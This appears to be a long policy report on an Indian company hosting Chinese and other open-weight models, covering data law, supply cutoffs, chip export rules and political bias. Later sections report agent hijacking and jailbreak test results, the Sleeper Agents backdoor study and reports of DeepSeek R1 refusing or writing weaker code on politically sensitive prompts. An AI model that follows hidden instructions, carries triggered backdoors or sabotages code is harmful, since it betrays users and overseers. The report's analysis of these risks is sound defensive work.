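Webindia123 reported that Krishnan credited open-weight models with keeping data in the country, but open weights alone don't ensure it. If the lender sent its loan file to a copy of DeepSeek hosted in California, the file would leave India even though the model's weights are open. The data stays in India if somebody runs the model there and stops copies of the data from leaving. Open weights matter because they let an Indian company do this without the developer's permission, which, on a charitable reading, is what Krishnan meant.

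Storage in India is also easier to buy than Sarvam's marketing suggests. OpenAI has offered it to some business customers since 2025. But American authorities can use a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, to demand data that an American provider controls, even when it is on a server in Mumbai. Sarvam is the trading name of Axonwise Private Limited, an Indian company, and its customers take their disputes to arbitration or the courts in Bengaluru. Sarvam therefore offers more Indian legal control than an American company's data centre in India, though some of the risk returns if an American supplier can read the data. Indian authorities can also demand the data, as Sarvam's terms acknowledge, so a newspaper protecting its sources might prefer a server abroad.

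Neither location nor legal control makes a system secure. A thief who copies prompts from a poorly secured server in Bengaluru can sell them anywhere. Sarvam's standard terms offer customers little compensation if that happens. They limit its liability to the fees a customer paid for the product over the previous twelve months or ₹1,000, whichever is greater, with exceptions such as gross negligence. A startup that sends 100 million tokens to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each month and receives 10 million back pays about ₹1,950 a month at the introductory price. After a year, it could recover at most about ₹23,400, unless an exception applied.

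### What Indian law requires

India's general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, allows companies to send personal data abroad unless the government restricts the transfer, though stricter rules for particular industries still apply. A business that sends its customers' records to Token Factory remains responsible for them under the Act, with Sarvam as its processor. The maximum penalty for failing to take reasonable security precautions is ₹250 crore, more than 100,000 times the liability cap of ₹23,400.

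Most of these duties are not yet in force. The timetable the government published in November 2025 gave companies until May 2027 to prepare, and older, weaker rules apply until then. This may explain why Sarvam's sales page claims "Full DPDP compliance" while the company's Trust Center marks the same law "In progress".

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which regulates banks and payments, is stricter about location. Since 2018 it has required payment companies to store payment data only in India, including copies held by their vendors. Since 2022 it has also required digital lenders to store their data on servers in India, so if the lender in Pune works online, it has a legal reason to prefer a service like Token Factory. Under the RBI's outsourcing rules, a bank stays responsible for what its technology suppliers do and must be able to audit them. Sarvam describes itself as "Aligned" with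 the RBI's framework for responsible AI, which began as a committee's recommendations in 2025. That description doesn't mean the RBI has approved Sarvam.

### What a buyer should ask for

A startup drafting advertisements can probably accept the standard terms after opting out of training. A bank or hospital should ask for more:

- A signed agreement that bars training on its data and sets a deletion time for prompts, answers, reasoning, logs and the cache. It should name the products it covers, because "zero retention" often has exceptions. In Mistral AI's *Zero data retention*, the French developer excludes agents, uploaded files and chat, among other things, since these have to store data to work.
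- A list of every supplier that handles requests, logs or encryption keys, with its location and the country whose law governs its parent company.
- The full SOC 2 report, which covers a fixed period in the past. If that period ended before Sarvam installed Token Factory's GPU clusters, the auditor can't have tested them.
- Proof that the machines running the model can't open connections to the internet, preferably from the buyer's own test.
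- A higher liability cap, and a written version of the Trust Center's promise to notify customers within two hours of discovering an incident.

Even a good contract requires the buyer to trust the operator. *Data Retention*, from Prem, a company that sells private inference, distinguishes services whose contracts forbid retention from those that use cryptography and special hardware to prevent it. A buyer who doesn't want to trust Sarvam's administrators should ask whether the company offers the second kind.

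The most cautious buyers can run the model themselves. Sarvam says it has installed systems for banks and government with no outside network connection. A bank can run an open-weight model offline on its own GPUs, with or without Sarvam, without sending loan files to anyone.

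## Can the supply be cut off?

A bank that runs a downloaded model offline keeps its data private, and nobody abroad can switch the model off. In June, two of the newest American models became unavailable overnight, which gave Indian officials reason to consider the risk of losing access.

### The June cutoff

Early that month the US government issued an export control directive on national security grounds. It ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut off both models worldwide without warning, according to *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’* (Seth, 2026). On 13 June Tejasvi Surya, an MP from India's governing party, complained that access had gone "overnight, without notice". Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "simply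 no alternative" to building sovereign AI.

Later that month, Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, raised the matter in Washington at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to build AI supply chains without China. India wanted to use models such as Claude in its digital infrastructure and public services, but he said it couldn't if it might lose access. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he told the news agency ANI (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). He left with the understanding that for "trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

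He put the American answer more strongly to Seth: "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", adding, "I think that was an assurance." Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, was more guarded in ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). He promised a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models and said the discussions were too sensitive to make public. Helberg didn't repeat the assurance there, so the evidence for it comes from the official who asked for it.

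Even a firm promise in those terms would cover only technology that the United States has already provided. Krishnan also said that the Americans were considering a review of models before release. Such a review would let the government withhold future models. ANI reported in *US Warns on AI Sovereignty Costs, Hails India as Key Tech Ally* (2026) that Helberg was warning countries not to spend heavily on copying existing technology. That is reasonable advice for a country that trusts its supplier, but his government had just given India a reason to doubt the United States.

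### Who could stop what

| | Foreign company's API | Hosted foreign model | Indian model on imported chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop it | The developer or its government | Sarvam or the Indian government | Sarvam or the Indian government |
| By what act | Closing accounts; an export order | Dropping the model; a ban | Dropping the model; a ban |
| How fast | Within hours | Within hours or days | Within hours or days |
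| What works the next day | The customer's own software and data, without the model | Copies on other operators' machines, unless a ban covers them | Copies on other operators' machines, unless a ban covers them |
| Who could hold up the next version | The developer or its government | The Chinese developer or Beijing | Sarvam, or Washington by restricting GPUs |

With an API, the developer controls every copy of the model. A customer in Pune who had built a product on Fable 5 would have kept the code and documents but would have had to find another model to run the product.

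DeepSeek cannot switch off the copy on Sarvam's machines. The people who could are mostly in India. Sarvam could drop the model because few customers wanted it, or go out of business. The Indian government could also ban it. In June 2020, two weeks after a deadly border clash, it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in a single order. In November, some officials were already talking about keeping foreign frontier models out of critical departments. An Indian bank that builds on DeepSeek should probably worry more about the Indian government than about DeepSeek.

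If Sarvam alone withdrew, the bank could take the same weights to another host or run them itself. The same is true of Sarvam 105B, whose weights are also public. But finding another Indian operator with enough spare GPUs might take weeks, and a bank that can't send its data abroad has fewer hosts to choose from.

### What a saved copy is worth

Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). If each parameter takes half a byte, a common compressed format, the model is about 1.5 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. India could keep copies in a dozen cities for very little money, but running even one takes many GPUs. An Nvidia H100, a GPU common in Indian data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an operator would need at least 19 just to hold the weights, and more to serve many customers.

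A saved model will keep working as it does now, but its operator would get no more improvements from the developer. The model has no information about events after its training. If somebody finds a phrase that overrides its instructions, the developer might fix that in the next release, but an operator with an old copy has to fine-tune the model or filter its inputs. Popular inference engines are open source and have contributors in many countries, so they would still get security patches even if every Chinese lab stopped releasing updates. A company that downloads free weights usually has no contract entitling it to support.

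### Permission to host

Sarvam also needs the right to sell access to its copies. That depends on the licence attached to each version.

DeepSeek and Z.ai released their main 2025 models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. Google wrote its own terms for earlier Gemma models and reserved the right to restrict uses it believed broke them. It released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights, though a user who breaks the conditions can still lose them. Neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 limits commercial hosting. The MIT licence doesn't include the word "irrevocable", but it has no clause for withdrawing permission, and a developer who tried to revoke the licence of a company already relying on it would probably struggle in court.

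Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a modified MIT licence that required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Sarvam could accept such a labelling rule. Before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Franzen reported only that Moonshot had promised "an open license", which could mean plain MIT or something stricter. Moonshot sells access to K3.1 Pro through its own API at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so it has a commercial reason to restrain hosts that undercut it.

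A stricter licence on the next Kimi model wouldn't by itself change the terms of the copy Sarvam already has. But developers can change terms between releases, so a customer planning to build on any of these models should ask Sarvam for the licence file that came with that exact version.

### Will Chinese developers keep publishing?

Chinese developers had good reason to publish their models' weights in 2026. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explains that giving the weights away meant other companies could run K3 on their own hardware, so the model could spread much further than Moonshot's GPUs allowed. Token Factory is one example. That incentive should last while American export controls keep Chinese labs short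 of chips, unless the shortage gets so bad that they can't train anything worth publishing.

In the autumn, Moonshot also kept its promise to release K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), records their release on that day. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model through its API since 23 October, which gave it 12 days without competition from other hosts. It could easily make that period longer. Alibaba went further in 2025, when it withheld the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, and published those of smaller ones.

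Each company would make commercial decisions like these separately, and Token Factory uses models from at least three Chinese developers. Only the Chinese government could stop them all at once. It could do so by adding model weights to its list of technologies that need an export licence, as it did with recommendation algorithms in 2020, during the American campaign to force a sale of TikTok. No such restriction prevented Moonshot's November release.

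On this evidence, a complete cutoff in 2027 looks unlikely. The best Chinese models seem much more likely to reach Indian hosts later than they do now, or in smaller versions.

### What a stop would cost

Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate. For each open-weight model, he calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

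If Chinese developers had published nothing after that day, Sarvam would still have Kimi and would lose nothing immediately. But Kimi's score would not improve, so its lag behind the closed models would grow by a day every day. If American open-weight models stayed as far behind the closed models as Ergo was, they would catch up with Kimi after about 12 weeks (177 minus 93 is 84 days), and Sarvam could then switch to them.

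| Days behind the best public closed model | At once | After 12 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese releases continue | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Chinese releases stop, American ones continue | 93 | 177 | 177 |
| Both stop | 93 | 177 | 458 |

The calculation assumes that the gaps stay constant, that American developers keep publishing, and that Indian hosts can get and run what they publish. It also leaves out any new Indian model. On those assumptions, a year without new Chinese releases would set India back about three months. If American releases stopped too, India would lose a full year of progress.

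The gaps depend on when they are measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, only because time had passed. The American figure is based on a model that was two days old. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI estimated, apparently in May, that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. If Kimi's true lag were four months, switching to American models would add about two months to the lag instead of three. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would put all the open ones further behind.

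On the index, Kimi scored 337, Ergo 323 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, 368. The best closed score had risen by up to 45 points in the previous 177 days. If it kept rising at that rate, a version of Kimi frozen in December 2026 would trail the best closed model by roughly 120 points a year later, up from 31. A security team defending a bank against attackers who use the newest models would notice the difference, though a lender that uses Kimi to summarise loan files might never notice it.

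The fallback also relies again on the supplier that caused the trouble in June, though that supplier would have less power. Washington can't recall Ergo from people who have already downloaded it, but it could try to stop Amazon from publishing the next version. In November it gave up one means of control by abolishing an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, but a directive to a single company was enough in June.

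### The chips underneath

All the models in Token Factory's catalogue, including Sarvam 105B, need GPUs that India doesn't make. The companies supplying the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised pool buy from the American companies Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). At least 14,376 of the 18,693 GPUs in the mission's first round, more than three-quarters, were Nvidia's. Sarvam says it bought Token Factory's chips privately, but they almost certainly come from the same few companies.

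American export rules for these chips changed two days after Token Factory opened. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it describes as carrying a higher risk of diversion. India isn't on that list, and the United States has kept it in one of its more favoured export groups since 2018, so an ordinary sale to an Indian company most likely still needs no licence. The new rule also formally ended the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington never enforced but which would have limited how many chips India could import.

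The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) suggests that India could attract data centres because of the restrictions on its neighbours. It might, but those data centres would also run on American chips. The US commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials, without waiting for Congress.

Another part of the rule applies worldwide, so it matters to Indian operators. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters and resellers need a licence for chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power, or about 760 H100s counted across linked sites. A data centre already above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence.

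This depends on whether a Chinese company receives the computing, so it shouldn't stop Sarvam from hosting DeepSeek for Indian customers such as a lender in Pune. It would matter if Moonshot, short of GPUs, rented a large cluster in India to serve its own users. That is plausible, because in October Indian officials told Business Standard that the government would probably encourage the mission's GPU suppliers to sell spare capacity to anyone worldwide, as Indian demand was too low. Those suppliers now have to find out who owns their customers. The penalties Washington is considering for tolerating evasion include new licence requirements for a whole country, which in India would also hurt companies with no Chinese customers.

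A ban on new chips wouldn't switch off the ones already in India. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance about chips for Chinese-owned companies that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using their existing chips until further notice. But chips do break. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, or about nine times a year for every hundred chips. Some of those faults need only a reset, and serving a model is usually gentler on the hardware than training one, so an operator without replacements could probably keep most of a cluster running for several years.

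A chip embargo would hurt India's own model-building sooner than its hosting. Sarvam can answer today's requests with the GPUs it has, but each new generation of models tends to need a bigger training cluster. Sarvam could therefore keep serving Kimi and Sarvam 105B for years, but it would find it much harder to train a successor to either.

India has no substitute ready. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said in early 2025 that the country would have its own GPU in three to five years. The Tata group is building a chip factory at Dholera, in Gujarat, with technology from Taiwan's Powerchip, but it is designed for 28-nanometre and older processes, several generations behind the one used for the H100. Huawei makes AI chips in China, but buying them would make India dependent on China instead of the United States. An Indian-designed GPU able to compete with Nvidia's would probably be made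 in Taiwan at first, where American rules also apply. Manufacturers there must presume that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval is a restricted data-centre chip, and the November rule narrowed the ways to prove otherwise.

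## Who controls what the model says and does?

Even if Sarvam has all the GPUs it needs and no government interferes, a DeepSeek model running on its machines will still refuse the questions DeepSeek trained it to refuse and write code the way DeepSeek trained it to.

### What the developer fixes

A developer trains a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. It picks up most of its knowledge at this stage, along with the slant of the text the developer included. In post-training, the developer rewards some answers and discourages others, which shapes the model's tone, its programming habits and what it declines to do. Both stages change the same weights, and the finished file has no labels showing which weights hold knowledge of Hindi grammar or make the model reluctant to discuss Tibet.

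Sarvam copies DeepSeek's weights, and its GPUs do the same arithmetic on them as DeepSeek's would. Hosting in India removes only the filters that DeepSeek runs around the model in its own service. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) points out that a restriction in the weights goes with every copy, while one in the serving software binds only the provider that runs it. China requires AI services to limit content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, so Chinese developers have a legal reason to put restrictions in the software, the weights or both.

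Models from non-Chinese developers can also pick up a Chinese slant. Fortune (2026) describes research in which several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from China's state-coordinated media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. Their training data evidently included such text.

### Arunachal Pradesh and other political questions

India governs Arunachal Pradesh as a state, but China claims it. In January 2025, the Indian news outlet Republic World (2025) asked DeepSeek R1 where Arunachal Pradesh is. DeepSeek replied, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope," while ChatGPT called it a state in northeastern India. NDTV got the same refusal when it asked whether Arunachal is an Indian state, and DeepSeek also deflected questions about the 1962 war between the two countries. Both outlets probably used DeepSeek's own chatbot with its filters, so their results can't show how much of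 the evasion comes from the model's weights.

In early 2025, the China Media Project, a US-based research group, made a comparison that is a better guide to Token Factory. India's IT minister had just said that Indian companies could host DeepSeek. The researchers put each question twice to the versions that two Indian companies offered, and to unmodified copies on servers that DeepSeek didn't run.

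One of the companies, Yotta, had launched its version as India's first "sovereign" chatbot. Its answers on China matched the unmodified model's, and it described China's human rights record in Xinjiang as "one of significant achievement and progress". When the researchers asked which country owns Demchok, a disputed area in the Himalayas, the chatbot sometimes repeated Beijing's claim and sometimes placed Demchok in Ladakh, in India. The test was small and reported without percentages, but it is about the closest anyone has come to testing an unmodified Chinese model under an Indian brand.

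The other company, Krutrim, belongs to the ride-hailing group Ola and seems to have adapted the full R1 model. Its version described the border areas as disputed and jointly occupied, which is much closer to the truth. But it refused every question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, including who he is, although the original R1 answered them in detail. It also refused to discuss India's fall in press freedom rankings, which Krutrim's own Indian-built model did discuss. An Indian operator can therefore change how a foreign model answers political questions, though this may not make its users any freer.

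Liu and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2026. They wrote 216 political requests in sets of three, all about lawful, non-violent activity. The requests in each set differed only in the city names and the word for the government. For example, one version named Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and the third two invented towns. The Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. General caution wouldn't explain that difference. The models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

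Their broader comparison of Chinese and American models is less convincing. The gap in refusals was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but randomly shuffling the "Chinese" and "American" labels produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time. The experiment also couldn't separate the effects of the weights from those of the filters around them, although the effect of naming China appeared in open-weight models too. The published examples use American cities to represent a foreign country, so the results don't show how Kimi would treat a request about a rally in Itanagar, the capital of Arunachal Pradesh.

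The closest evidence on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Sarvam sells, concerns its predecessor, V4 Flash. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested V4 Flash on 152 pairs of similar prompts. One prompt in each pair was about China, and the other didn't mention it. V4 Flash either refused the politically sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured China.

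A lender in Pune that wants a summary of a loan file can ignore all this, but a textbook publisher or a ministry's helpline can't. The law may also matter to them, because it is an offence in India to publish a map of the country that doesn't match the official one.

### Security of generated code

Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of R1's raw weights, without DeepSeek's filters. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, described the client in 121 ways and repeated each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. An AI judge rated the code. On a sample of 85 programs, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy compared with a human reviewer.

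R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt did not describe the client. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the task.

Each description produced 250 programs, so the number of vulnerable programs rose from about 48 to 68. Lawfare reasonably suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most striking case. With 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, chance alone might produce one gap nearly that large. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure, but it doesn't give the rates.

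Its evidence on refusals is harder to dismiss. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied that it couldn't help. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

An Indian company could encounter this without doing anything political. The Tibetan government-in-exile is in Dharamshala, and a contractor building a payroll system for a Tibetan school there might well put "Tibetan" in the prompt. However, CrowdStrike didn't test any Indian place names, and R1 is nearly two years old.

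### Resistance to malicious instructions

Instructions hidden in an email or web page can make an AI agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data or run harmful code. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, calls this agent hijacking.

In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528) with four American ones. Its tests included publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the jailbreaks got harmful answers from the DeepSeek models in 95 to 100% of tests and from the American models in 5 to 12%. VentureBeat reports that the DeepSeek models were also 12 times more susceptible to hijacking.

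At least one Chinese developer has since done better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid 31 publicly available attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none hijacked the model. They then used an automated system that continually generates new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external safeguards switched on but ran GLM-5.2 from its weights alone, so an Indian host might narrow that gap with its own filters.

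GLM-5.2 refuses less consistently. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent such work either, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation by the research group FAR.AI, describes DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards as brittle. An Indian host inherits the developer's decisions about what is too dangerous to help with, and has to add its own rules if it disagrees.

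Few of these tests used the exact versions that Sarvam sells. Its current list, Sarvam AI's *Models*, now includes Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B.

| Model in Sarvam's catalogue | Closest version tested | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | V4 Flash | Political answers |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4 Pro | Safeguards |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | K2.6 and K3 | Political refusals (K2.6), help with hacking (K3) |
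| GLM 5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Hijacking and safeguards |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Qwen3.8 Max | Political refusals |

The largest gap in the evidence is on code security, because CrowdStrike's main results are for R1, which Sarvam doesn't list. Even models with the same version name can behave differently, because hosts can compress the weights differently or add their own instructions. CAISI warns that tests through another company's API may give different results.

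### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour someone has hidden in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour.

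The researchers had built those models to misbehave, so the experiment is no evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot has done the same. Albergotti writes that the fear of backdoors in Chinese models has never had solid evidence behind it. CrowdStrike's Tibet result slightly resembles a trigger, but the company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected the code it writes.

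The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software, where an inspector can read the code. Weights are billions of numbers with no readable instructions, so inspectors mostly have to try inputs and watch what happens. If the trigger is one sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences. A tester who tried a million every second for a year would cover about three in every trillion.

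Researchers can also look inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents a method for finding differences between models without knowing in advance what to look for. The paper identifies an internal feature in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it associates with alignment with the Chinese government. That is encouraging, but a backdoor that almost never activates leaves far less evidence than political slant, which affects many ordinary answers.

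Developers have a strong reason not to plant a backdoor. Anyone can study published weights for years, and a single discovery could ruin a company that wants customers worldwide. A backdoor in a general-purpose model therefore seems unlikely, though a government with one valuable target might think the risk worth taking.

### What an operator can do

Because Sarvam holds the weights, under licences that mostly permit changes, it has more options than a company that rents a closed foreign model.

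An operator can start by following CrowdStrike's advice to test a model in the setting where it will be used and not rely on general benchmarks. The method Liu and colleagues used would suit India well. The operator could send the same request about Itanagar and then about Chennai, or for a Tibetan client and then for a Tamil one, and compare the answers. It would have to repeat the test for every new version of the model.

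Fine-tuning can change the test results. The best-known example is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity had experts list about 300 topics that China censors, then trained R1 further on some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples and reported that the censorship was gone and that maths and reasoning scores had barely changed.

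Compression can undo that repair. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. It resisted censorship at full precision, but when compressed it again gave refusals that matched the Chinese government's line. Hosts routinely compress models to save memory, so an operator has to test the exact version it serves.

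An operator can also use distillation, training a new model on an older model's answers. CTGT did this with V4 Flash, and the new model acknowledged evidence that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. The findings could both be right, since they concern different models and CTGT tested only one pair.

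Filters check the text that goes into a model or comes out of it. They cost little and are easy to change, but they can only block a bad answer about Demchok, not write a good one. They would also probably miss a subtle flaw in 2,000 lines of code, which code scanners and human reviewers are better at catching.

Restricting a model's tools helps even when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. If an assistant can read a bank's email but can't send anything, it can't forward customer records to an attacker. This protects against both a backdoor in the model and a malicious message in the inbox.

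Customers can also use several models. A bank could have Gemma or Sarvam 105B review code that DeepSeek wrote, because models from different developers are less likely to share a flaw. Developers often train their models on each other's outputs, though, so a second model isn't a fully independent check.

### What Sarvam says it checks

Sarvam AI's *Trust Center* lists guardrails against prompt injection (the technique behind agent hijacking), filters for sensitive content in inputs and outputs, and evaluations recorded for each model version. The company's sales page also promises "content safety filters built in". These statements are about its products in general. Sarvam AI's page for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash doesn't mention any test for political bias or security, and the only "known limitation" it lists is that the reasoning and the answer share a token limit.

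Sarvam did more for its own models, which it fine-tuned on India-specific safety scenarios, according to CIOL. It could easily publish each hosted model's answers to a few hundred questions about India, including some about the border. Until it does, customers will have to run that test themselves or assume the models answer badly.

Customers can pay Sarvam AI to change how a model behaves. Its *Custom models trained on your data* describes a service in which the customer sets the tone and refusal policy, and Sarvam fine-tunes a model, tests it against those requirements and hands over the weights. The same process could remove a political slant for a bank or add one for a ministry.

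Sarvam AI's standard terms also give it some control, allowing it to refuse to process or amend any content, including a model's output, without notice. The permitted reasons include legal and moral obligations but end with "or otherwise". A newspaper concerned about Krutrim's silence on Modi should ask Sarvam what it filters and who decides.

### Should the rule depend on origin or use?

Officials told Business Standard in November that critical departments in both central and state government might have to avoid foreign frontier models. The government has also asked sectors such as defence, which is building its own offline systems, to consider models developed under the IndiaAI Mission. One official said that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading frontier models, but that figure means little without a named test.

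Just Security argues for ignoring a model's origin and setting standards that any model could pass, American or foreign. It doubts that any Chinese model would come close to passing today. GLM-5.2's record against public hijacking attacks suggests that this doubt is too sweeping. Just Security also counts backdoors among the things that testers can measure, which is too optimistic, because testers can find some backdoors but can't show that a model has none.

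The best argument for a rule based on a model's origin is that, if tests can't rule out hidden behaviour in a model that helps run a missile system, officials have to rely on what they know about its developers and training data.

A model's nationality is a poor measure of who controls what it says and does. A ban on non-Indian models would treat Google's Gemma and Moonshot's Kimi alike, although India's relations with the United States and China are very different. It could also let through an Indian company's fine-tuned copy of DeepSeek, unless the government defines an Indian model more carefully than it has so far. Even an Indian model should not be used in a power station's control room if a malicious email can hijack it.

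A rule based on use would set requirements according to the damage a model could do. A department that summarises public documents could use any model that passes basic tests. A chatbot that answers the public's questions about the border would need an India-specific evaluation and probably fine-tuning. For weapons and critical infrastructure, the government could require a model whose training data and methods Indian officials have examined, and then put it through the same hijacking tests as a foreign one. An Indian developer could meet that requirement far more easily than DeepSeek could, so a model's origin would still matter in practice.

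The November proposal already regulates models partly by how they are used, because it singles out critical sectors. A complete ban within those sectors would be too broad. Attackers will use the best models they can get, and a team defending a military network may need a stronger model than India can yet supply. The team could run a foreign model offline on copies of its logs, without access to tools, and have only its own staff act on the live network.

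## What an Indian-trained model adds

Long before Token Factory, people were arguing about how Indian Sarvam's models were. On 23 May 2025 the company released Sarvam-M, a 23.6-billion-parameter model it made by fine-tuning Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral. About a third of the training samples were in Indian languages, according to NVIDIA's model card, *sarvamai / sarvam-m*. To get them, Sarvam translated 30% of its coding, maths and reasoning prompts and half of the others.

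Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, called the launch of Sarvam-M "embarrassing" because the model had only 23 downloads in two days. That was unfair, since two days of downloads are little evidence of a model's quality. Others objected that the government had chosen Sarvam a month earlier to build India's own large model, and the company had now released a French model with some further training. This objection was reasonable if the aim was to learn how to build models, although Sarvam never hid where the base came from and reported large gains over Mistral's original in Indian languages and maths. Sarvam has since withdrawn the model from its API.

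### How Sarvam 30B and 105B work

In February 2026 Sarvam announced the two models it had trained from scratch. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, which lets a model hold many parameters but use only some of them for each token. A "dense" model, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, uses all its parameters for every token. In Sarvam 105B, 31 of the 32 layers each contain 128 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters, and a router that scores them for each token. The token passes through the eight experts with the highest scores, which may differ from one token to the next, plus one that handles every token. Training determines what each expert does, and the result is often hard to describe, so experts don't correspond neatly to subjects such as law or languages such as Tamil.

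Sarvam 105B therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model a tenth of its size. The GPUs still have to hold all the parameters, since the router could pick any expert for the next token. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that a compressed version takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on a single Nvidia workstation card.

| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
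|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion |
| Experts the router picks | 6 of 128 | 8 of 128 |
| Tokens in pretraining | 16 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

The figures for active parameters here come from Sarvam AI's official model cards, *Sarvam-30B* and *sarvam-105b-fp8*. Some news reports gave lower figures. The smaller figure here leaves out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers.

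Sarvam AI pretrained its 30B and 105B models on code, web text, maths and specialist knowledge, with a substantial share of the text in the ten most-spoken Indian languages, according to its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. It also generated a lot of synthetic text. In post-training, it rewarded the models for answers it could check, such as a correct sum or a program that ran.

Sarvam's model card advertises strong performance in 22 Indian languages, but its current developer documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, lists ten and English. A state government that needs Santali or Manipuri should test the model before relying on the claim of 22.

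### What came from abroad

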